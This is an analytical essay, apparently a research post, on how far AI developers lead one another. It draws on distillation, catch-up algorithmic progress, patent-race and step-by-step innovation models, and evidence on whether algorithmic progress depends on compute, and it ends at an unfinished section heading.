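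Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies use their own large models this way to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they can also use a competitor's model. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of setting up thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation saved Chinese companies from investing in their own data pipelines. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because its models would be among those copied.

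Distillation trains the follower's model to imitate the leader's answers but doesn't reveal how the leader trained its model to produce them, so the follower may be no better prepared to build the next model. The follower also needs a capable model to start from, and Anthropic concedes that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of compute. A stronger model can also write code and do research for the follower, which speeds up the follower's own discoveries, including ones the leader has not made.

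Knowing that a problem can be solved can save a follower much of the cost of solving it. Suppose a company could try ten approaches to a problem, at equal cost, and thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them works. It will need 5.5 attempts on average if one works, and will try all ten if none does. Over many such problems, it would make about 45 attempts for each success. Once a competitor has announced a solution, and if that solution is one of the ten, a follower needs only 5.5 attempts on average, even without knowing how the competitor did it. Being told which approach works reduces this to one. In this invented example, the announcement removes nearly nine tenths of the cost, and a leak of the method removes most of the rest. A leader that sells a product reveals that the product is possible, even if it keeps the method secret.

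### Catching up with an old level

Several of these channels work only for capabilities that somebody already has, which makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency, A, by how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one, which is catch-up progress. A leader cares more about frontier progress, or how much new methods improve the largest model it can train. The two would be equal if every method saved the same share of compute at every scale and nobody learned from stronger models. Frontier progress is much harder to observe because nobody spends a frontier training budget on last year's methods just for comparison.

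In the December 2025 forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher argued that recent catch-up progress has been far faster than the roughly threefold a year in older estimates. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on a broad index of benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in their compute over time. An average of the slopes, weighted by judgment, implied that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 60-fold a year, or by half every two months.

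Scher presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes, and the figure is uncertain. The median slope implied only 16-fold a year. Scher's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Developers do not publish the training compute of many leading models, so some of the inputs are guesses. Small models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use if their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

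Distillation is the most important complication in forecasting leads. Suppose a leader spends 10²⁶ operations training a model, and a year later another developer matches it with 10²⁴ by training on its outputs. Comparing the two training runs shows a hundredfold gain in efficiency, but the gain disappears if the second total includes the compute used to train the first model. The gain is still real for the second developer, because the first model already exists. The leader cannot use distillation in the same way to train a better model, because it has no stronger model to learn from.

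*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies the same reasoning to the cost of running models. That cost has fallen about threefold a year for a given quality, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and the post attributes most of the fall to small models distilled from ever better large ones. The post also provides a useful contrast to Scher's figure. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open training program, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a saving of about 600-fold. The post suggests how this might break down:

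| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The split is a guess by a writer who admits to having no experience training language models, but the total does not depend on it. A 600-fold saving over seven years is about 2.5-fold a year, including hardware. If the cost had fallen 60-fold a year, the same training run would now cost less than two millionths of a cent. Scher's data cover later and much more capable models, so both rates could be right for the models they describe. Costs may fall fastest in the first year or two after someone reaches a new level of capability, because the first model to reach it was built to be good rather than cheap and developers can start learning from it. If so, a 60-fold yearly rate is a poor guide to how fast the cost of reaching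 a given level falls over a decade, and an even worse guide to how fast the leader improves.

### Why the lag to the frontier may barely shrink

If a forecaster assumed that A grows 60-fold a year for everyone and that training compute grows fourfold, they would conclude that the leader's effective compute grows 240-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be only five months behind, instead of the 11 months implied by threefold growth in A. This forecast overstates how fast the leader improves and assumes that catching up starts as soon as the leader reaches a new level.

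In practice, a follower has to wait. The leader tests a model before releasing it, and the follower then needs time to study the model, collect outputs and train its own. Let d be this delay, h the logarithmic rate at which the cost of matching the leader's model falls once the delay is over, g_C the growth rate of training compute, and c the leader's compute advantage. The follower reaches the leader's old level when growth in its own compute and the falling cost have together made up for that advantage:

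g_C τ + h(τ − d) = ln c.

Solving for the time lag gives

τ = (ln c + hd)/(g_C + h).

This holds if the follower could not have reached the level by the end of the delay through growth in compute alone. With c at 10 and compute growing fourfold a year, the lags are:

| Yearly fall in the cost of an old level | Lag without a delay | Lag with a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 months | 13 months |
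| 60-fold | 5 months | 8 months |
| 3,600-fold | 3 months | 6 months |
| Unlimited | 0 months | 4 months |

When followers already catch up quickly, speeding them up further shortens the lag only slightly. If the leader holds its models back, raising the catch-up rate from 60-fold to 3,600-fold shortens the lag by less than two months, and no rate brings it below four months. The leader can cancel this gain by holding its models back for longer. At a 60-fold rate, each extra month of delay adds about three weeks to the lag.

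Meanwhile, the cost of reaching the old level keeps falling. A year after the delay ends, matching the leader's model costs a sixtieth of what it did, and many small developers can afford it. By then the leader has released better models, and the follower is eight months behind those too. An observer who tracks only the old level will see the leader's advantage collapse rapidly and miss this continuing lag.

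## Whether leaders or followers invest more: patent races and step-by-step innovation

The lag between two developers also depends on how much each invests in research. The models so far mostly take research inputs as given, but a company decides every year how much of its compute to devote to research, and its position may affect that decision. A leader may cut back on research once it feels safe, which makes the feedback coefficient k in the gap equation negative. A follower may give up once it sees no hope of catching up, which makes k positive.

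Economists have studied this choice with models of patent races. In a patent race, several firms spend money on research towards the same invention, and the first to find it gets a patent while the others get little or nothing.

### What an incumbent has to lose

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled the patent race as an auction, in which the firm that spends the most is certain to win. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) explains why an incumbent monopolist can outbid a newcomer. Suppose the incumbent will earn 10 a year if it wins. If the newcomer wins, the two will compete, and the incumbent will earn 3 and the newcomer 4. The newcomer will bid at most 4, its gain from winning. The incumbent will bid up to 7, the difference between 10 and 3. It can outbid the newcomer because the two firms would together earn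 3 less in competition than the incumbent would earn as a monopolist.

The incumbent's advantage disappears if the invention is drastic, meaning so good that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can charge. The newcomer would then earn the full monopoly profit and bid as much as the incumbent. The advantage also depends on the patent being the only way into the market and on the incumbent having no competitors beforehand. If many similar firms already compete and the invention is a small improvement, a newcomer may have more to gain than any of them.

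Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent. In the example, a newcomer that wins could sell its patent to the incumbent for anything between 4 and 7. Salant concluded that if such sales are possible, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. The incumbent may still keep its monopoly by buying the patent, without doing the research itself.

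The incentive to stay ahead also depends on how fiercely firms compete. Gilbert describes a model by Jan Boone in which firms start with different production costs and bid for a cheaper process. When competition is aggressive, the most efficient firm values the process most, so leaders tend to stay ahead. When competition is weak, the least efficient firm values it most and can catch up or overtake.

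### Why uncertainty can make an incumbent try less

Research spending doesn't usually guarantee success. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, let it buy only a better chance. If a firm's success rate is s, its probability of making the discovery before time t is

1 − e^(−st),

and more spending raises s. For drastic inventions, this reverses Gilbert and Newbery's result. Suppose the incumbent earns 5 a year from its old technology, and whoever makes the discovery will earn 12. If the newcomer is unlikely to succeed soon, the incumbent gains only 7 by succeeding, because it gives up the 5 it already has. The newcomer gains 12. If the newcomer is about to succeed, the incumbent will lose its 5 anyway, so its incentive rises towards 12 but never exceeds it. On balance the incumbent invests less. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a successful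 incumbent replaces its own profits. The auction has no such effect for drastic inventions, because somebody will win the patent at once and end the old profits whatever the incumbent does.

Reinganum's result extends to some, but not all, non-drastic inventions. Gilbert notes that one can easily construct examples in which the old technology remains a close substitute and the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a newcomer.

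Etro argues in *Innovation by Leaders* that free entry can also remove the replacement effect if the incumbent commits to its research spending in advance. When the incumbent spends more, fewer outsiders enter, so the discovery comes at about the same time. The incumbent's spending therefore no longer hastens the end of its existing profits, and the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider.

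Evidence from one industry points in the other direction. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) studied hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when incumbents innovated more slowly than entrants. But this doesn't prove the replacement effect, because incumbents might also have higher costs of innovating.

### When a small lead makes the rival give up

In Reinganum's model, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so no firm can be ahead in the research itself. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), experience raises the chance of success. In the paper's first model, firms can only do research at one speed, so the firm that starts earlier always has more experience. The patent is worth enough to justify research by one firm, but not by two firms competing from start to finish.

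With these assumptions, a head start of a single day is enough to make the follower drop out immediately, even though it might have won by luck. As both firms gain experience, the leader is the first to reach a point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on the leader will never quit, so the follower must quit because it would still lose money on average. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to start.

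The result changes if the follower can leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader in expected progress. Fudenberg and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. If research has two stages, a follower that is lucky in the first may enter the second before the leader. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

A numerical example shows how the second mechanism works. Suppose the patent is worth 20, and in each period a firm can stop, advance one step at a cost of 1 or advance two steps at a cost of 3. If the firms are level, both advance two steps. If one is at least two steps behind, it drops out and the leader advances one step at a time. If the leader has three steps to go and the follower four, both choose at random. The leader takes one step with a probability of 3/7 and otherwise takes two. The follower drops out with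 a probability of 8/9 and otherwise takes two steps, which draws it level only if the leader takes one. Being level at that point is worth 7, so the follower's expected gain from taking two steps is 3/7 × 7 = 3, which equals the cost.

A larger prize makes firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but it does not bring a follower that is two steps behind back into the race. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks to zero, even a one-step gap makes the follower quit. Secrecy about progress can therefore keep a race close, because a leader that cannot see its rival's progress has to keep investing.

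### Does the gap tend to grow or shrink?

Most research takes several steps, with uncertain progress along the way. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a two-player race for a single prize and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertain progress, the rival mattered more. In the main model of Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader exerts more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. A lead therefore tends to grow, although luck can reverse it.

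Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink. They found that it tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. Suppose a wider gap would raise the leader's payoff from 6 to 8 and lower the follower's from 2 to 1. The leader would gain 2 by widening the gap, while the follower would save only 1 by preventing it, so the leader tries harder. If the follower's payoff would instead fall from 3 to 0, the follower would try harder. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent outbids its rival for the same reason, because combined profits are higher if it stays a monopolist.

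Combined payoffs also include the cost of effort, which complicates the prediction. Two firms that race hard when they are level can both save money once one is clearly ahead, and this favors a growing gap. But Budd and colleagues also found that patterns of effort can sustain themselves, so that in some equilibria the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favors the leader.

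A follower may also invest more than the leader because a leader with a large stock of knowledge can cut its spending and still have a good chance of success. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's success rate depends on both its current spending and its accumulated knowledge. If each addition to the stock of knowledge raises the success rate by less than the one before, the follower always invests more than the leader. If additions have increasing returns, a follower still works to catch up once its own stock is large enough.

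In the experiment *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, participants mostly did not behave as Harris and Vickers predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Level competitors did invest more near the end, but participants generally invested more as they made progress. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that leaders reliably invest more when they have a small lead, though company boards may calculate more carefully than laboratory volunteers.

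### Innovation one step at a time

A patent race ends when one firm wins, but firms in most industries keep improving their products. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models this ongoing competition. Each industry has two firms. When the leader innovates, or when either firm innovates while the two are level, that firm's production cost falls by a fixed factor. A follower must draw level with the leader before it can try to get ahead. In the main model, catching up takes a single innovation, however far behind the follower is.

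The firms usually invest most when they are level. A level firm earns little because its rival can match its price, so it gains a lot by getting ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this motive escaping competition. A firm with a comfortable lead has less to gain from another step. Drawing level helps a follower, but it isn't worth much in itself if competition between equals is fierce.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, derived exact formulas for a simpler case, in which the leader can never be more than one step ahead. If nobody can copy, a leader earns 1 and a follower earns nothing, the innovation rates are

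x₀ = √(2c) for each level firm, and

x₋₁ = √(x₀² + 2) − x₀ for the follower.

The parameter c measures competition between level firms. It is 1/2 if they collude and split the profit a leader would earn, and 1 if competition leaves them no profit. Raising c from 1/2 to 1 increases the innovation rate of level firms from 1.00 to 1.41 and lowers the follower's from 0.73 to 0.59. Firms leave the level state sooner and take longer to return to it, so the share of time they spend level falls from 27% to 17%.

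Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction that competition widens gaps between firms, using data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured the gap by how far each firm's productivity was below that of the best firm in its industry. More competitive industries had larger gaps. Innovation, measured by patents and citations to them, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They used reforms such as privatizations to help separate the effect of competition on innovation from the reverse effect. They had no similar way to separate cause from effect for the gaps, so that result is a correlation.

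### A worked example with a gap of up to two steps

How often a lead is large depends on both investment and copying, which a small example can combine. Let two developers be 0, 1 or 2 steps apart, where a step might be a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. This is the layout of the simplest model in Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*. The rest of the set-up is as follows:

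- Level developers earn 0.25 a year each. A leader earns 0.75 when it is one step ahead and 1 when it is two steps ahead. A follower earns nothing.
- A developer that pays x²/2 a year makes x innovations a year on average. Each one moves it forward one step.
- At a rate of q times a year, the follower copies everything the leader has, and the gap falls to zero. On average, this closes a share q of the gap each year, as δ does in the gap equation, but it happens all at once.
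- A leader two steps ahead can go no further, so it stops investing.
- Both developers discount future profits at a rate r of 10% a year.

Let v₂, v₁, v₀, v₋₁ and v₋₂ be the value of a developer's business at each position, from two steps ahead to two steps behind. A leader that is one step ahead then satisfies

r v₁ = 0.75 − x₁²/2 + x₁(v₂ − v₁) − (x₋₁ + q)(v₁ − v₀).

The terms on the right are its profit, its research cost, its expected gain from moving further ahead, and its expected loss from the follower drawing level by innovation or copying. It chooses x₁ to make the right side as large as possible, which gives x₁ = v₂ − v₁. It therefore innovates at a rate equal to what one more step is worth. Similar equations hold at the other positions. Solving them together gives these innovation rates per year:

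| Copying rate q | Each level developer, x₀ | Leader, one step ahead, x₁ | Follower, one step behind, x₋₁ | Follower, two steps behind, x₋₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.003 |

In every row, developers invest the most when they are tied, and a leader invests more than a follower one step behind. A follower two steps behind invests almost nothing. Copying reduces everyone's investment, because a lead doesn't last and a follower can wait to catch up by copying.

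To find the share of time at each gap, write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the shares. Over a long period, the developers must enter each state as often as they leave it:

2x₀p₀ = (x₋₁ + q)p₁ + qp₂

x₁p₁ = (x₋₂ + q)p₂

The first line equates departures from the level state with returns to it. The 2 appears there because either developer can break a tie. The second line equates moves into the two-step gap with moves out of it. If q is 0.5, the second line gives p₂ = 0.96p₁, and the first gives p₀ = 0.98p₁. The shares must add up to 1, so each is about a third.

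| Copying rate q | Time level | Time one step apart | Time two steps apart | Steps the frontier advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 12% | 85% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0.40 |

Faster copying narrows the gap partly by resetting it more often. If the developers kept the innovation rates they chose at q = 0.5, raising q to 2 would leave them level 63% of the time. When they can adjust their effort, they are level 82% of the time, because they put less effort into getting ahead. A forecast that treats research effort as fixed can therefore understate how much a gap narrows when diffusion speeds up. Holding the same rates fixed makes little difference when copying is removed. The developers would then be two steps apart 89% of the time, compared with 85% when they choose their effort.

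The frontier moves fastest at the middle copying rate. Too much copying removes the reward for innovating, while too little leaves the developers far apart, and then neither invests much. The example exaggerates how much too little copying slows the frontier, because a leader two steps ahead stops investing completely. But Aghion, Harris and colleagues found the same pattern for most parameter values in their full model, which has no limit on the gap.

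### When leaders pull away

Copying may be easier when the gap is small than when it is large. Acemoglu and Akcigit study this case as a question of patent policy, and recommend giving more protection to leaders that are further ahead. They argue that protecting large leads gives an incentive to every firm that might reach one, including a firm that is only slightly ahead, although a large gap discourages research by both firms and weaker protection would close it. They call this incentive the trickle-down effect. In their calibrated model, the best policy of this kind raises yearly economic growth from 1.86% to 2.04%, while weakening protection equally for all leaders lowers growth.

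In the worked example, suppose copying continues at a rate of 0.5 when the gap is one step but becomes impossible at two. Developers that are level double their innovation rate, from 0.68 to 1.35, even though conditions at gaps of zero and one are unchanged. The rate for a leader that is one step ahead triples, to 1.56. The developers now spend three quarters of their time two steps apart, compared with a third before. An AI company that became much better at keeping secrets once it was well ahead would have a similar effect. Its rivals would try harder to build a large lead first, and whichever company succeeded would stay ahead for longer.

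Low interest rates can also help leaders widen their lead. Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, use a step-by-step model to argue that lower rates encourage all firms to invest but give leaders a strategic advantage, which grows as rates approach zero. This favors a leader far enough ahead to expect lasting profits, because low rates make distant profits more valuable. In the worked example, the interest rate r and the copying rate q affect innovation rates only through their sum, so a lower interest rate encourages research just as slower copying does. But it barely changes the gap, because a limit of two steps leaves a leader little room to entrench itself. With q at 0.1, cutting r from 10% to nearly zero raises the share of time the firms spend two steps apart only from 76% to 78%.

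Slower diffusion has a much larger effect in the example, and it may have had a large effect in the American economy too. Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, used a step-by-step model to compare explanations for rising market concentration and slower turnover among US firms. They concluded that the most important was slower diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to laggards. They inferred this slowdown largely from how well it explains the other trends, so the conclusion depends on the model.

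### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The winner-take-all prize in patent-race models fits AI poorly. The second company to reach a capability can still sell it, usually for less, and no patent stops it from using a method it discovered independently. Step-by-step models are more realistic, at least while no single advance decides the contest, because in them profits depend on the size of the gap between companies and the contest continues after each advance.

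The replacement effect, Reinganum's reason for an incumbent to invest less, is probably weak for a company that mainly sells AI models. Rivals will soon make its current model obsolete even if it doesn't, so it has few existing profits to protect. This is close to the case where a newcomer is about to succeed, in which the incumbent has almost as much incentive to invest as the newcomer. The effect should be stronger for a company with an older business that AI could displace, such as Google with its search advertising.

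The prediction that a distant follower gives up depends on the follower caring only about profit. A government may pay for a national AI developer that will never lead, because it doesn't want to depend on a foreign one. Staying in the race also costs less when copying is cheap. Chinese developers have kept investing despite a lag of several months and far fewer chips, which fits poorly with the models in which a small lead drives everyone else out. It fits better with the worked example, where a follower makes little effort of its own and depends on copying, though DeepSeek's research shows that some followers make more effort than that.

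AI developers also progress along several dimensions at once. One can be ahead in training methods and behind in running models cheaply, and a follower can combine published methods with a discovery that the leader has not made. A follower can therefore get ahead in one area without first matching the leader in all of them. By Fudenberg and colleagues' reasoning, this chance to leapfrog should keep followers competing.

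The most serious problem with applying these models to AI is the assumption that both developers can buy research on the same terms. In most of these models, a follower that wants to try harder spends more. An AI developer that cannot get chips can't do that, however strong its incentive. A follower might therefore work hard, as in Doraszelski's model, in a race between two well-funded American companies, but this is less likely in a race between an American company and a Chinese one under export controls. A compute advantage can preserve a lead even if the leader has become complacent.

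In most step-by-step models, a developer uses each innovation immediately, so its rival can see and copy it. Aghion, Harris and colleagues extend their model to let a leader shelve an innovation to keep the follower from learning about it. In their simulations, a leader sometimes did so, but never when its latest innovation put it only one step ahead. An AI company can withhold a new model from release and still use it in its own research while selling an older one. Its lead in methods may then be larger than its lead in released models.

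## Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Most of the models so far assume that research compute produces better methods. If it does not, a developer with more chips has no special advantage in finding them. The assumption is plausible but hard to test, because compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency have grown together for more than a decade.

### Why a trend does not reveal its cause

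For some time, the standard estimate of progress in language models came from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They analyzed hundreds of models and found that better methods halved the training compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over 2012 to 2023, that adds up to a 22,000-fold gain. Their equation made efficiency depend on the date alone, but the same data would fit other equations equally well. Suppose that

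ln A = a + bt + s ln C + r ln R.

Here a is a constant, t is the date and b is the progress that arrives with time, whatever anyone's compute. The coefficient s is how strongly efficiency rises with training compute, C, and r is the returns to research compute, R. If both kinds of compute grow at steady rates, g_C and g_R, efficiency grows at the rate

g_A = b + s g_C + r g_R.

The trend gives only one number, g_A, but the equation has three unknown coefficients. If efficiency triples every year while both kinds of compute quadruple, then b = 1.10, s = 0.79 and r = 0.79 each fit perfectly when the other two coefficients are zero. The predictions of these three explanations differ only when compute departs from its trend. Economists call this an identification problem. Research staff numbers have also been rising, which makes the problem worse.

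Newer estimates give a different rate of progress but do not solve this problem. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. Comparing developers on the same date gives some variation in compute, but a developer with more compute may also have better methods. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the 2024 paper's authors, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

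The same problem arises inside a single company. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. Allowing for that extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. But Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from the incentive, so the argument only shows what probably happened.

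### What experiments on language models found

Experiments can avoid the identification problem because researchers can change one thing at a time. Gundlach and colleagues, who traced 88% of the logarithmic gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, ran two sets of experiments.

In their ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the way the model represents word order. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute relative to a long short-term memory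 network (LSTM), the design that many language models used before the Transformer, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

In the scaling experiments, they trained models of many sizes to see whether the savings grow with compute. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted these curves:

LSTM: 39.7 C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: 86.2 C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute rises, so its advantage grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C operations. Dividing that by C gives the saving, which is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4. By this calculation, the saving is about 15-fold at 10¹⁶ operations and about 3,000-fold at 10²², if the curves continue that far.

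A "retro" Transformer, with four components reverted to early versions, had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The later improvements to these components therefore save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, and that proportion is small. Scale-dependent innovations, whose savings grow with compute, account for most of the reconstructed progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of this study to estimate how much new methods would have helped if training runs had not grown. At the frontier, where training runs did grow, methods up to 2025 brought a 21,400-fold gain. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain was 155-fold, about half as large on a log scale, and nearly all of it came from the switch to the Transformer.

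The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, changes the total gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. In both cases, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap with Transformers.

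Two independent estimates give some support to Gundlach and colleagues' curves at moderate scales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used results from the original Transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold saving, and Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch. The curves give 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, which is somewhat higher but of the same order. Nobody has done a similar check at the scale of recent models.

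The study may also understate scale dependence because it treats mixture-of-experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the network, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two other papers that estimate savings of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both papers the saving grows with compute.

### Discovering a method and benefiting from it

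A developer may need compute to discover a method, to benefit from it, or both. The Jones equation covers only discovery.

The Transformer took fairly little compute to discover, but it helps most in large training runs. Its inventors' larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, about a fiftieth of what a competing system of similar quality had used. Sanderson and colleagues explain that a Transformer can process all the words in a passage at once, which makes good use of many chips, while its overhead is a burden for small models. The Chinchilla rule also helps most at large scale, but finding it took many compute-intensive training runs. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, already worked in the small networks of 2016 and remains useful in large ones.

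Discovery can depend on the size of experiments as well as their number. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A researcher who can run only small tests may also discard a method that would have worked very well in a large model.

Needing compute for discovery favors a leader only as long as its methods stay private. Needing compute to benefit favors it even if every method is public. The Chinchilla rule is a clear example. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Chinchilla showed that they should increase the training data in about the same proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the saving from switching to the new rule. It gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰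 operations, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. If two developers with budgets of 10²² and 10²⁴ had both been following the old rule, the same public paper would have helped the larger one about five times as much. (Many developers never disclosed which rule they followed, so the actual gains are uncertain.)

The effect on leads follows from letting efficiency depend on training compute. If both developers use the same public methods, and the efficiency these give is proportional to C^s, a leader with c times the follower's training compute is c^s times as efficient. The ratio of their effective compute is

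c × c^s = c^(1+s).

Complete diffusion closes the methods gap in the gap equation, but it cannot close this one, because a follower that has the methods still cannot use them at the scale where they work best.

The table below applies this to a leader with ten times the follower's research and training compute. In every row, efficiency rises threefold a year and both kinds of compute rise fourfold, so an observer would see the same trend.

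| What makes efficiency rise | Do methods spread? | Ratio of effective compute | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | Immediately | 10 | 11 months |
| About half time, half larger training runs (s = 0.39) | Immediately | 24 | 15 months |
| Larger training runs alone (s = 0.79) | Immediately | 62 | 20 months |
| Research compute alone (r = 0.79) | Never | 62 | 20 months |

The last two rows give the same 20-month lead, although methods are completely public in one and completely secret in the other, but a follower would need different things to close it. If larger training runs are the whole explanation, a follower that gets the leader's training compute can match the leader with its next model, and stealing the leader's methods wouldn't help. If private research is the explanation, stealing the methods would close about 9 months of the lead, and getting the leader's training compute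 would close the other 11.

The ratio in the second row also depends on which older method serves as the baseline for efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of the same series of ever larger Transformers grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. In the second row, changing the baseline from an LSTM to a Transformer would reduce the ratio from 24 to 10 and yearly efficiency growth from threefold to 1.5-fold. The lag would still be 15 months, because it comes from comparing the developers' models directly. Forecasts that allow for scale-dependent innovation are therefore safer when they give the lag in months rather than in multiples of effective compute.

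### Gains that need little compute

If every important method worked only at large scale, a developer with few chips could make little progress. To test whether this is the case, Sanderson and colleagues sorted methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at high compute, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention (which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent, and layer normalization and FlashAttention (a faster way to run the Transformer's central calculation) as compute-independent.

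They then trained small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together gave up to a 3.5-fold saving in compute. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. That trend fits the classification, but the compute-dependent methods did not produce a gain at either size, so the evidence that they help comes from large models trained by others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an account of similar tests, gives multi-query attention as an example of a compute-dependent method. Multi-query attention saves memory, which matters little in a small model but a great deal in a large one.

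Sanderson and colleagues' main example of progress under a chip shortage is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that the model's full training took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.8 million on the more powerful H100 and performed about as well or worse, which suggests an 11-fold saving. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on hardware cannot stop all algorithmic progress.

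That conclusion is sound, but DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that methods advance without much compute. One of its main methods is mixture-of-experts, which Sanderson and colleagues classify as compute-dependent, with the largest benefits above 10²³ operations. DeepSeek had enough chips to reach that scale, and reportedly many more than the final run needed. A developer with a hundredth of its compute could have read the same papers and gained much less. DeepSeek's chief executive also said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. The comparison with Llama involves different chips and several improvements at once, so it does not show how much any one method contributed.

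Better training data may help small developers more than changes to the model do. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or about 1.5-fold a year, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.2-fold a year. The earliest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the result agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the model after the Transformer save little compute at small scale.

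Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. In their view, its main contribution was to make large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages, which benefits only developers with a lot of compute. Improvements to data may instead help less as compute grows. A small model has room for only the best text, while a large one can learn from much more of it, and Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the data eventually made results worse as compute rose. Such a method has a negative s, so it narrows the gap between a large developer and a small one when both adopt it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which leading companies use widely, so their result may not describe the data work that matters most now.

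### Does past scaling exaggerate progress?

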